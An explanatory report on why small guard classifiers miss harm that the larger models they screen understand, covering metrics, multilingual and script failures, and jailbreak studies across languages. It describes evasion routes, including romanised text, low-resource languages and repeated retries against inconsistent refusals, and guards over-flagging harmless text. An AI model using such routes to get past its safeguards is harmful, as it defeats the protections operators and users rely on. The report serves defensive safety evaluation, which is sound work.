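# Knowledge gaps between guard classifiers and the models they screen

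## What a guard model does and how it can know less than the model it screens

A guard model is a classifier that reads the text going into or coming out of a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and labels that text safe or unsafe under a written policy that defines violations. The service then delivers or blocks the text based on the label. The larger model is the screened model. Many papers call it the "policy model", which is confusing because the name has nothing to do with the written policy.

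A guard reads every message, so operators want it to be cheap to run and usually make it much smaller than the model it screens. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built a guard for Meta from the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, partly to keep running costs down. Smaller models tend to learn fewer languages, less slang and fewer of the references that make a sentence offensive in one country and inoffensive in another. A user can therefore write something that the screened model understands but the guard does not. The guard then misses harmful requests and blocks harmless ones that look like abuse.

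A guard can check the user's prompt before the screened model sees it, the response before the user sees it, or both. Inan and colleagues treat these as separate tasks because users mostly request information and assistants mostly provide it. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe but the response is not, so a guard that checks only prompts would let the advice through. The two tasks also require different knowledge. A guard checking prompts has to understand whatever slang or dialect the user chose, while the response may well be in plainer words, which a guard with a small vocabulary is more likely to understand.

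### Kinds of guard

The simplest guard is a word list, which flags any message containing a listed word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested one made from HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words in more than fifty languages. The Hindi test sentences were in Latin letters and the lexicon's Hindi entries were in Devanagari, so the list matched nothing, raising no false alarms but missing all of the hateful sentences.

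A small encoder classifier reads the whole text in one pass and returns a score for each label without writing any words. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and compares it with guards that have 7 to 27 billion.

Those bigger guards are ordinary language models trained further, or fine-tuned, on labelled examples. Inan and colleagues labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses for Llama Guard and trained it on three quarters of them. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category of violation. Ten thousand examples can teach a model a policy, but the guard has to get nearly all its knowledge of languages from its base model. Inan and colleagues warn that all of the fine-tuning data and most of the earlier training data were in English. Later guards train on far more examples.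 The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million samples and support for 119 languages and dialects, in models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. But Chinese and English make up nearly half of those samples, and all the languages outside a list of thirteen together make up only 5.6%.

A general-purpose language model can act as a guard with no special training if the operator puts the written policy into its instructions and asks for a verdict. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a short instruction, a detailed one, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. The two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), with 20 and 120 billion parameters, fall between prompted and fine-tuned guards. OpenAI trained them to reason from whatever policy a developer supplies. According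 to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, this avoids the retraining that a conventional classifier needs every time the policy changes. Supplying a new policy changes the rules the guard applies, but it doesn't add to the guard's vocabulary unless somebody writes the new terms into the policy.

A probe is a small classifier that works on the internal activations of the screened model, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. *Safe responses matter* (2026) trains one probe per layer of the model and releases an answer if more than half of the chosen probes classify it as safe. A probe can use what the screened model has learned, while every other kind of guard has to rely on its own knowledge. Operators can also combine guards in a cascade, running a check that needs little compute on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one on doubtful items.

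### Counting the errors

Suppose a guard reads 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The counts are invented.

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the guard passes, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. It is low if either precision or recall is low.

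This guard's miss rate is four times its false-positive rate, but it wrongly blocks 45 messages and lets only 20 harmful ones through because harmless messages are more common. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), on a small guard for responses in many languages, makes the same point about a standard multilingual test set. Only 16.6% of the responses in it are unsafe, so even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than misses. The imbalance is worse in any service where harmful messages are rarer than in this test set.

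All of these figures depend on the guard's cut-off. Most guards give each item a score between 0 and 1 and flag anything above the cut-off, which is often 0.5. Lowering it catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless content. Two other measures cover every cut-off at once. One is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the guard scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect guard scores 1. If the guard in the table gave only yes-or-no labels, and ties counted as half, its AUC would be (0.80 + 0.95) / 2, or 0.875.

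AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off changes. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful examples, which is 0.10 in the table, so figures from test sets with different shares are not comparable. Inan and colleagues report 0.945 for Llama Guard on their own test prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. Some of that drop may come simply from harmful examples being rarer in ToxicChat.

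None of these numbers applies to a language that the test left out. GLiGuard, a small model, averages an F1 of 87.7 (out of 100) over five sets of prompts, and the best of the larger guards gets 89.4. All five sets are in English, so the near tie may only mean that English safety tests require little knowledge that a small model lacks.

### Why a guard gives a wrong label

A guard model may pass a hateful sentence in Tamil because it never learned the expression, or because it recognizes the expression but misapplies the written policy. It may also score the sentence well above ordinary Tamil but below a cut-off that was chosen on English data. The first problem calls for teaching the guard the vocabulary, the second for improving its judgement, and the third for resetting the cut-off using a few hundred labelled Tamil sentences.

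*CuRSE-Bench* (2026) has a fairly clean example of an expression the guard may not know. It comes from image generation, where the guard reads the text prompt for a picture. Llama Guard 4 blocked 37.1% of the culture-specific religious prompts, whose harm lies entirely in a symbol, and 58.2% of the political ones, which more often describe something visibly wrong. The same guard applied the same rules to both groups, so missing knowledge is the most likely explanation for the difference, although the rules may also cover the two subjects unevenly.

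A guard's misapplication of its policy is easiest to see when the words are familiar. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared eight systems' labels for 300 social media posts, each containing one of three well-known slurs, with labels from people in the communities concerned, who had marked each use as reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Llama Guard 3's policy forbids content that demeans or dehumanises people. Affectionate use of a slur within a group does neither, yet the guard flagged reclaimed uses at high rates and classified them as hate.

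Rewriting the rules helped less than hoped. When Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for spotting reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mostly because the guard had become more lenient about everything. A lack of knowledge probably plays some part too. Where language models explained their verdicts, the explanations covered what a slur does to its target much more fully than how a community uses it.

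The threshold is the most mechanical cause. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer, on tasks that included content safety, in 14 languages. They set each model's threshold so that 95% of the answers it accepted in English were correct. With the same threshold, only 90% of accepted answers in Tamil were correct, which doubled the error rate. Across all languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, while confidence fell by only 1.8.

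Resetting the cut-off with labelled examples from the target language recovered most of the loss, giving 93.7% with 50 examples and 94.9% with 500. But to get back to 95% in Tamil, the models could answer only 60% of items, compared with 85% in English, and would have to pass the rest to a person or another system.

AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it helps to separate a bad threshold from the other two causes. A guard with a high AUC in some language and a high miss rate there needs a new threshold. If the AUC is also low, moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Sabadin and colleagues found a toxicity classifier with both problems. Its typical score for harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, but the threshold was 0.5 for both. As a result, it missed 54% of implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, and wrongly flagged more harmless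 sentences in Portuguese. Its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in all eleven languages, so no threshold would have made it a good guard.

### When ignorance lets harm through

The knowledge gap between a guard and the model it screens is the set of expressions and references that the screened model understands and the guard does not. This gap is dangerous because the screened model can answer a harmful request competently, and nothing outside that model will block the answer. The other cases carry less risk. If both models understand a harmful request, the guard can block it. If neither does, the guard will probably pass it, but the screened model will return something useless. If only the guard understands the request, it blocks something the screened model could not have answered usefully anyway.

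What remains is the screened model's own training to refuse. Putting these together gives the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer:

harmful share that gets through = u × (1 − r) × m

Here u is the share of harmful requests that the screened model understands, r is its refusal rate on those, and m is the guard's miss rate on what is left. The numbers below are invented.

| | u | r | m | Gets through |
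|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.15% |
| A second language, which the screened model reads well | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 4.5% |
| A language the screened model barely reads | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45% |

The guard performs worst in the last row, but ten times as much harm gets through in the row above it. About thirty times as much harm gets through in the second language as in English. The guard accounts for a factor of ten, and weaker refusals account for a factor of a little over three.

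The last row is safe only while the screened model understands few requests in that language. Suppose the operator keeps the old guard but replaces the model with a newer one that understands 90% of those requests and refuses as often as before. The share that gets through rises from 0.45% to 8.1%. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed "safety-capability parity" as the remedy, meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

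Here m is the guard's miss rate on harmful requests that the screened model would answer, whereas most benchmarks report the miss rate on all harmful requests. If the two models learned safety from similar data, they will tend to fail on the same odd phrasings, and m will be higher than the benchmark figure. Suppose the screened model understands 1,000 harmful English requests and fails to refuse 30 of them, while the guard misses 50 of the 1,000. If 15 of those 50 are among the 30, then m is 0.50 rather than 0.05, and the English row becomes 1.5%.

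The miss rate m is also not the risk by itself. Kuamr and colleagues define "residual risk" in words as the probability that the model produces harmful content and the guard then accepts it, but their formula assumes that the content is already harmful, so it gives only the miss rate. Ranking languages by miss rate alone would put the barely readable language at the top of the list.

The formula also leaves out the harmless requests that a guard blocks, which need a separate count. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) provides one for a real pipeline, sorting every prompt by whether the guard blocked it at the input, the model refused it, the guard blocked the output, or the user got an answer. In one configuration, the guard blocked 24 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive caution, and the model refused only three more.

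### Requests to a model and posts between people

The same classifiers are often also used to moderate what people write to each other on a platform. Inan and colleagues list some differences between the two jobs: people write in a different style and at a different length than language models, the harm in their posts is mostly hate speech, and there are no prompt-response pairs to judge. For knowledge gaps, the important difference is that moderation has no screened model. The standard is what human readers understand, because a threat does its damage if its target understands it. So u is effectively 1, nothing stands in for r, and the share of harm that gets through is the miss rate. A guard that misses 90% of harm in a small language lets 90% of it through on a platform, while the same guard in front of a model that barely reads the language let through 0.45%.

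Sabadin and colleagues compared five moderation systems, three of them guard models, with individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than the speakers at telling implicit hate from harmless sentences that resemble it. The human labels can be unreliable too. French accounts for three of the four exceptions, and the French annotators had called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful.

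The three guard models were also tested outside the task their developers had trained them for, which was judging requests to a language model. In an extreme case from Chance and Chang's audit, WildGuard, a guard for conversations with language models, labelled every reclaimed slur a harmful request, although none of the posts was a request. A miss rate from a hate-speech suite is therefore a poor substitute for m in the formula, even when it comes from the right guard and language.

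## How detection changes across languages and scripts

Sabadin and colleagues tested five moderation systems in eleven languages, using native speakers as the standard. The systems were the HurtLex word list, a toxicity classifier, the 0.6-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard trained on 17 languages, including all eleven in the test. Comparing the two Qwen3Guard models gives a rough idea of how much a larger guard helps in each language.

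### Five systems in eleven languages

The sentences came from HateCheck, an English test suite for hate-speech detection, and Multilingual HateCheck, which covers ten other languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked them. For each language, the test used about 140 sentences of implicit hate, which demean a group without a slur, profanity or an open insult. It also used several hundred harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as those that quote it to condemn it or swear without attacking anybody. A system that reacts only to offensive words will get both kinds wrong.

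The human standard is the balanced accuracy of individual native-speaking annotators, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless sentences correctly passed. For yes-or-no labels, balanced accuracy equals AUC, so the annotators' scores can be compared directly with the guards'. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably below the annotators, by 6 to 55 points.

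| AUC | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Mandarin | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Increasing model size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the average AUC in nine of the languages from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic, AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi, which the suite writes in Latin letters, it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers had little trouble with either language.

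The gap between the best and worst language grew from 0.20 with the small guard to 0.29 with the larger one. The small guard's scores are close together because they are not far above chance in any language. The gap grew because the larger guard improved a lot in nine languages but stayed near 0.5, the score expected from guessing, in the other two. PolyGuard, which comes from a different developer, has a gap of 0.33 and scores lowest in the same two languages.

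It is not obvious why Arabic is one of them. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Arabic makes up 4.7% of the training samples, more than French (3.0%) or Spanish (2.7%). Polish is not among the thirteen languages that the report lists separately, yet the 8B guard reached 0.77 in Polish. The suites contain the same kinds of case in each language but use different sentences, so the Arabic sentences may be harder for a guard.

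The cut-off adds another complication. The next table shows what share of hateful sentences each guard flagged, and then what share of harmless ones.

| Flagged, hateful / harmless | English | Arabic | Hindi (romanised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 85% / 41% | 50% / 43% | 28% / 23% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91% / 26% | 37% / 29% | 23% / 20% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 99% / 61% | 84% / 69% | 60% / 57% |

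In romanised Hindi, all three guards barely distinguished hateful sentences from harmless ones, flagging both at almost the same rate. The large Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the hateful sentences, compared with 72% for the small one, because it flagged slightly fewer sentences of both kinds.

All three guards also had their lowest false-positive rate of the eleven languages in romanised Hindi, because they rarely flag anything written in it. An operator who looked only at false positives would wrongly conclude that Hindi speakers get the fairest treatment. A guard can also have high rates of both false positives and misses in the same language. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences than in any other language and missed 16% of the hateful ones, almost three times its miss rate in any other language except Hindi.

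These numbers have several limits. The suites' developers generated the sentences from templates, with only about 20 per language for implicit hate, so small differences between languages mean little, but the 69-point gap in the 8B guard's miss rate between English and Hindi is well beyond the 24 points expected by chance. HateCheck has been public since 2021, and some of it may be in the guards' training data, which would make them look better than they are. None of the eleven languages is truly low-resource, and the tests fell outside the guards' intended task. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and Kingston advises it. They tested no Tuteliq product and released their code and outputs. Their ties to the company are more relevant to the paper's argument that moderation should look at behaviour, not vocabulary,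 than to the scores for each language.

### Splitting the text into tokens

A guard turns a message into a label in several steps, each of which can work worse in one language than in another. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts the tokens into numbers and combines them, layer by layer, into a representation of what the message means. It then uses what it learned from labelled examples to turn that representation into a score, and compares the score with the cut-off.

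Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from the most frequent letter sequences in a large body of text, most of it in Latin script. Common English words therefore get their own tokens, while the tokenizer splits words in rarer scripts into fragments, sometimes single bytes. One character in these scripts can take three bytes, compared with one for a Latin letter.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, measured how many tokens Qwen3, the model family Qwen3Guard is built on, needs for the same passages in 111 languages. Hindi needed more than four times as many tokens as English, and Odia, a language of eastern India, about ten times as many, although the passages had similar numbers of characters. A language's script predicted its token count better than the amount of available text did. Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 officially supports, needed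 more tokens than Māori and Amharic, which it doesn't.

The model then has to reassemble the fragments. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, the name "Layla" enters as "L", "ay" and "la". The model has assembled "Lay" by its first layer and the whole name by its fifth. A small guard that does this for every word probably has less capacity left to judge the sentence.

Token counts do not explain the failure in romanised Hindi, though. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compared formal text in twelve South Asian languages, written in native script and in Latin letters. The PolyGuard version in the eleven-language test is based on Qwen2.5, whose tokeniser needed only 28% to 75% as many tokens for the romanised text. PolyGuard therefore probably received fewer tokens than it would have for the same Hindi in Devanagari, but it still failed to distinguish hate speech from harmless speech.

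Romanising text doesn't always save tokens. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) found that romanising Ukrainian raised its token count on five of six tokenisers, with the largest increase, 19%, on Llama 4's. In all five languages where the paper compared two scripts, the script that dominates the web in that language needed fewer tokens.

### A change of script

A model's knowledge of a language in one script may not carry over to another script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) looked at which internal features respond to native-script text, romanised text and English. The features for romanised text were largely separate from those for the other two. This separation persisted in larger models that understood romanised text better.

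A guard can learn to read romanised text if it is trained on enough of it. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) trained small encoder models on romanised text from the beginning, and they did only 1.3% worse on average than models trained on the native scripts. In the eleven-language test, the toxicity classifier was weak overall, but its AUC of 0.64 in romanised Hindi was its best result in any language and well above those of the three guards. PolyGuard's training data probably contained little romanised text, because its developers machine-translated about three quarters of the examples and translation software normally writes Hindi in Devanagari.

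The most direct evidence on script comes from Bangla. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) takes 2,049 test prompts in Bangla script and adds two versions of each, one in Latin letters and one with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The request stays the same, so any change in the label comes from the way it is written. The paper tests PolyGuard, Llama Guard 3 and IndicGuard, a 4-billion-parameter guard for ten Indic languages. The table gives results for the safe prompts and for the most dangerous ones, which ask for help with things like weapons or serious crimes.

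| | Dangerous, Bangla script | Dangerous, mixed | Dangerous, romanised | Safe, Bangla script | Safe, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 83.8% flagged | 81.4% | 55.5% | 2.3% flagged | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 83.6% flagged | 81.6% | 48.5% | 10.6% flagged | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 63.5% flagged | 59.3% | 63.1% | 1.0% flagged | 19.8% |

Across all unsafe prompts, romanising the text raised PolyGuard's miss rate from 32.7% to 60.4% and IndicGuard's from 30.3% to 62.9%. These totals include insults that make no request, which a guard's own policy may allow, so the figures for dangerous prompts are a better guide to missing knowledge. A model romanised the prompts and nobody checked the results by hand, so miss rates may differ on text that real users type. Their spelling could well be harder for the guards, because romanised Bangla has no standard spelling. Romanised Bangla also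 drops distinctions that the Bangla alphabet makes, such as vowel length, and writes several different consonants as "s".

### Mixed languages

Code-switching did much less damage than romanising in the Bangla test, but this may be because Kabir and colleagues made the mixed text by replacing single words with their translations and leaving the rest in Bangla script, which often produces sentences nobody would write. Real code-switching tends to involve a change of script too. Annotators for *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) noted that people who mix Hindi and English in casual messages mostly write both in Latin letters. A test that keeps the Hindi words in Devanagari therefore omits the change of script, which is the harder part of the problem.

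A model can also understand a mixed or romanised message and still label it wrongly. *Script Gap* (2025) tested language models on sorting health messages in Indian languages by urgency. Romanised messages were the main form of communication in the real service it studied, and the models performed 8.6% worse on them on average. The models often identified the right symptoms in their written reasoning, but their final classifications were less reliable. They seem to have had trouble turning a message they understood into a label, which is also a guard's job.

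### Too few labelled examples

A guard's base model may know a language well even though the guard has seen few examples of harm in that language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guard, attributes poor results outside English to this gap. It says the guard can reason in other languages, but "its decision boundary was never exercised in them".

*CultureGuard* (2025) compares two guards with the same base model. The one trained on English safety data averaged 64.2 across languages, and the one trained on multilingual safety data averaged 81.7. English examples transfer to some extent, since 64.2 is better than guessing, but multilingual data removed much of the shortfall without a larger or more knowledgeable base model.

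The training examples also have to be in the script the classifier will screen. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier to sort Bangla prompts into four levels of severity. Trained on Bangla script alone, it scored an F1 of 87.2 on that script but 39.4 on romanised text, even though the base model's training data had included romanised text. Trained on romanised text alone, it scored 80.2 on romanised text and 44.7 on Bangla script. With all three versions of the prompts in the training data, it scored at least 84 on each.

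### Scores at a different level in each language

The last step compares the score with a cut-off. Typical scores can differ between languages, as they did for the toxicity classifier in French and Portuguese. Across all eleven languages, the classifier's miss rate tended to be low where its false-positive rate was high (correlation −0.73). The classifier performed close to chance in every language, so whether it made more misses or more false positives depended mostly on how high its scores were in that language.

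Romanising Bangla prompts barely changed the share of dangerous prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged (63.5% before, 63.1% after), but it raised the share of safe prompts flagged from 1.0% to 19.8%. More than four fifths of those safe prompts were customer complaints about a product. Llama Guard 3 seems to have scored romanised text higher in general, which kept the flag rate for dangerous prompts steady and hid a loss of accuracy. PolyGuard flagged fewer dangerous prompts and more safe ones after romanisation, which no change of cut-off could have caused.

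Du and colleagues' remedy, a separate cut-off for each language, would not help in romanised Hindi. The 8B Qwen3Guard has an AUC of 0.54 there, so a cut-off low enough to catch 90% of implicit hate would also flag close to 90% of the harmless look-alikes.

### African languages

Two 2026 studies cover languages with far less text available than any in the eleven-language test. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on about 1,000 prompts in each of ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and Zulu. About half of the prompts are unsafe, so random guessing would give an F1 of roughly 50. Nearly half of the guards scored 53.1 or lower. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guards were more likely to flag harmless prompts.

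Larger models did not always score higher. ShieldGemma scored 53.1 with 9 billion parameters and less with 27 billion. The best open model in the study, with a score of 90.6, was AfriqueQwen3.5, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters that its developers had adapted to African languages. It isn't a guard, which suggests that proficiency in the language mattered more here than training in moderation.

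*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards on conversations between a user and an assistant, each paired with a written policy. The the first test had both the conversations and policies in English, the second had the conversations in ten African languages and the policies in English, and the third had both in the African language.

| F1 | All in English | African conversation, English policy | All in the African language |
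|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Only DynaGuard and the two gpt-oss-safeguard models can work from any policy that an operator supplies. The other five apply their own rules, so a low English score may only mean that those rules differ from the supplied policy. For these five, the change in score from English to other languages is more informative than the English score itself. PolyGuard's score doesn't fall at all, but this doesn't necessarily show good detection, because about half of the conversations violate their policy and a guard that flagged every conversation would score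 around 67.

The language of the policy matters too. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost almost 30 points when Abdullahi and colleagues translated the policy as well as the conversation, so an operator using it for African languages should probably leave the policy in English. DynaGuard did better with the translated policy, however, so it is worth testing both versions with each guard. With the policy in English, models also did much worse in some languages than in others, misclassifying 19% of Swahili conversations but 41% of those in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo.

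Some of that difference may come from the translations. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and filtered the results with an automatic quality score. Native speakers of four languages checked 20 items each to set the threshold for that score, which the team then applied to the remaining languages without a native-speaker check. They dropped Tumbuka because its translations were so poor, and had only 39 test conversations left in Nyanja. Azime and colleagues also machine-translated English prompts, but had native speakers review and correct the text.

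### What it means for a guard to support a language

When a developer lists a language as supported, it can mean that the base model was trained on text in that language, that the guard was trained on labelled examples in it, or that someone tested the guard in it. These tests were often translated from English.

PolyGuard's claim to cover 17 languages rests largely on a test translated from English. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate an English safety test into the other 16 languages, giving 29,000 items in all. Human annotators checked a sample of 50 items per language, drawn from both the training and the test data, and rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average. PolyGuard's F1 for harmful requests on this test was 87.1. On sentences that native speakers had written or checked, its AUC was 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi, though Arabic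 and Hindi are both among the 17 languages. The two tests also differ in task, so translation isn't the only possible reason for the difference. Still, a translated test contains things that English speakers ask, in standard spelling and the standard script. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses the same translated test to measure multilingual performance, and its training data in other languages are also translated from English.

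Guards with longer lists of supported languages rely even more on transfer from one language to another. The Qwen Team claims support for 119 languages and dialects, but describes translating its labelled data into only 15 additional ones. For most of the others, the guard probably depends on what its base model learned. *CREST* (2025) explicitly relies on transfer. It describes a guard for 100 languages with labelled data in only 13, chosen so that each of the other languages is similar to one of them.

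*IndicGuard* (2026) reports that its guard wrongly flagged none of the safe prompts in XSTest. In an outside test, Kabir and colleagues found that the guard flagged 10.6% of safe prompts in Bangla script. The two tests used different prompts, so the results don't contradict each other, but the developer's XSTest figure would have been a poor guide for a Bangla service.

Few tests are written in the target language rather than translated into it, and the effect of this is hard to separate from other differences between test sets. The Bangla collection includes 108 test prompts based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. Six general-purpose models, acting as classifiers, gave the right severity level for 9% of these, compared with 24% for a set translated from English. But most of the local prompts belong to the highest severity level, and the models tended to rate such prompts one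 level too low even when they detected the danger, so part of the difference comes from the mix of severity levels.

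## What the screened model understands and refuses in the same languages

A guard that misses harmful requests in Hausa or romanised Hindi does little damage if the screened model cannot understand them or reliably refuses them. In 2023, refusals were far from reliable. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) found that GPT-4's safeguards failed on under 1% of harmful requests in English but about 79% when attackers could try several low-resource languages.

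*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set still in use, which consists of 315 harmful English prompts and native speakers' translations of them into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the prompts in English and to an average of 10.2% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. When an attacker could try every language and needed only one to work, the figure rose to 27.3%, so part of the danger came from having several attempts.

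*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduces XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages that covers 14 kinds of problem, from insults to attempts to override the model's instructions. Most of the prompts were originally in Chinese. Google Translate produced the other versions and professional translators corrected them. ChatGPT's answers were unsafe 1.0% of the time in English and 37.4% of the time in Bengali.

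These rates reflect several causes. The model may be unsafe in every language, the prompt may be hard to recognise as harmful, or the translation may have changed what the prompt asks for.

### Separating the causes

Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tried to separate them in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They ran MultiJail on 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most at four settings of sampling randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of ten languages, giving about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses as safe or unsafe, and its verdicts on a sample of 300 matched two human graders' 93% and 97% of the time.

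The analysis uses item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here the model is the pupil, the harmful prompt is the question, and a safe response is the right answer:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first inner bracket is the model's robustness and the second is the difficulty it faces. The values below are invented.

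| Term | Meaning | English | Bengali, ordinary prompt | Bengali, prompt with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general robustness | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| δ | This model's extra strength or weakness in the language | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| β | Hardness of the prompt in English | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ | Difficulty of the language for all models and prompts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
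| α | How sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| P(safe) | | 95% | 92% | 73% |

For the last column, robustness is 1.85 and difficulty is 1.35. Multiplying the difference of 0.5 by 2 gives 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73. The model therefore answers this prompt unsafely 27% of the time in Bengali, compared with 5% in English, and nearly all of the increase comes from τ. An average over all Bengali prompts would not show this.

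If every prompt gets harder in Bengali, raising γ once fits the data as well as raising τ for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also set δ, γ and τ to zero for English, which makes English the baseline.

### When English is the weakest language

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model was less safe in English than in any other language, including the low-resource ones. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five for Claude, so the count depends heavily on how many versions of Grok were in the study. Counting each model once, the result is six of 16 models. The Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models followed the older pattern more closely and often did worst in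 Swahili or Javanese.

On XSafety, English was again the weakest language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but not the same 22. The reversal appeared in eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. Which models are weakest in English seems to depend on the prompts as well as the developer. Most XSafety prompts were first written in Chinese, so the reversal probably doesn't occur only because prompts written in English work best in English. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for it.

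Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a prompt on some of ten attempts and answering it on others. This helps a user who keeps trying. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests. If it always refuses the same 90%, trying each request ten times still gets answers to only 10% of them. If it has a 90% chance of refusing each attempt, independently of the others, ten attempts get at least one answer 65% of the time. A guard that reads only the prompt and gives it a fixed score won't stop these retries if it misses the prompt the first time, because the score stays the same.

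In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder to refuse than in English, and in Swahili 34% were, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but mistranslations produced some of the largest values. For example, a request to hot-wire a car was translated into Bengali as one about warming a car up, so models often answered it and the analysis recorded a very large safety gap. Some of the English originals are also doubtful tests of refusal, since GPT-5.2 judged that 45 of the 315 could easily pass as harmless.

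### Whether a refusal shows understanding

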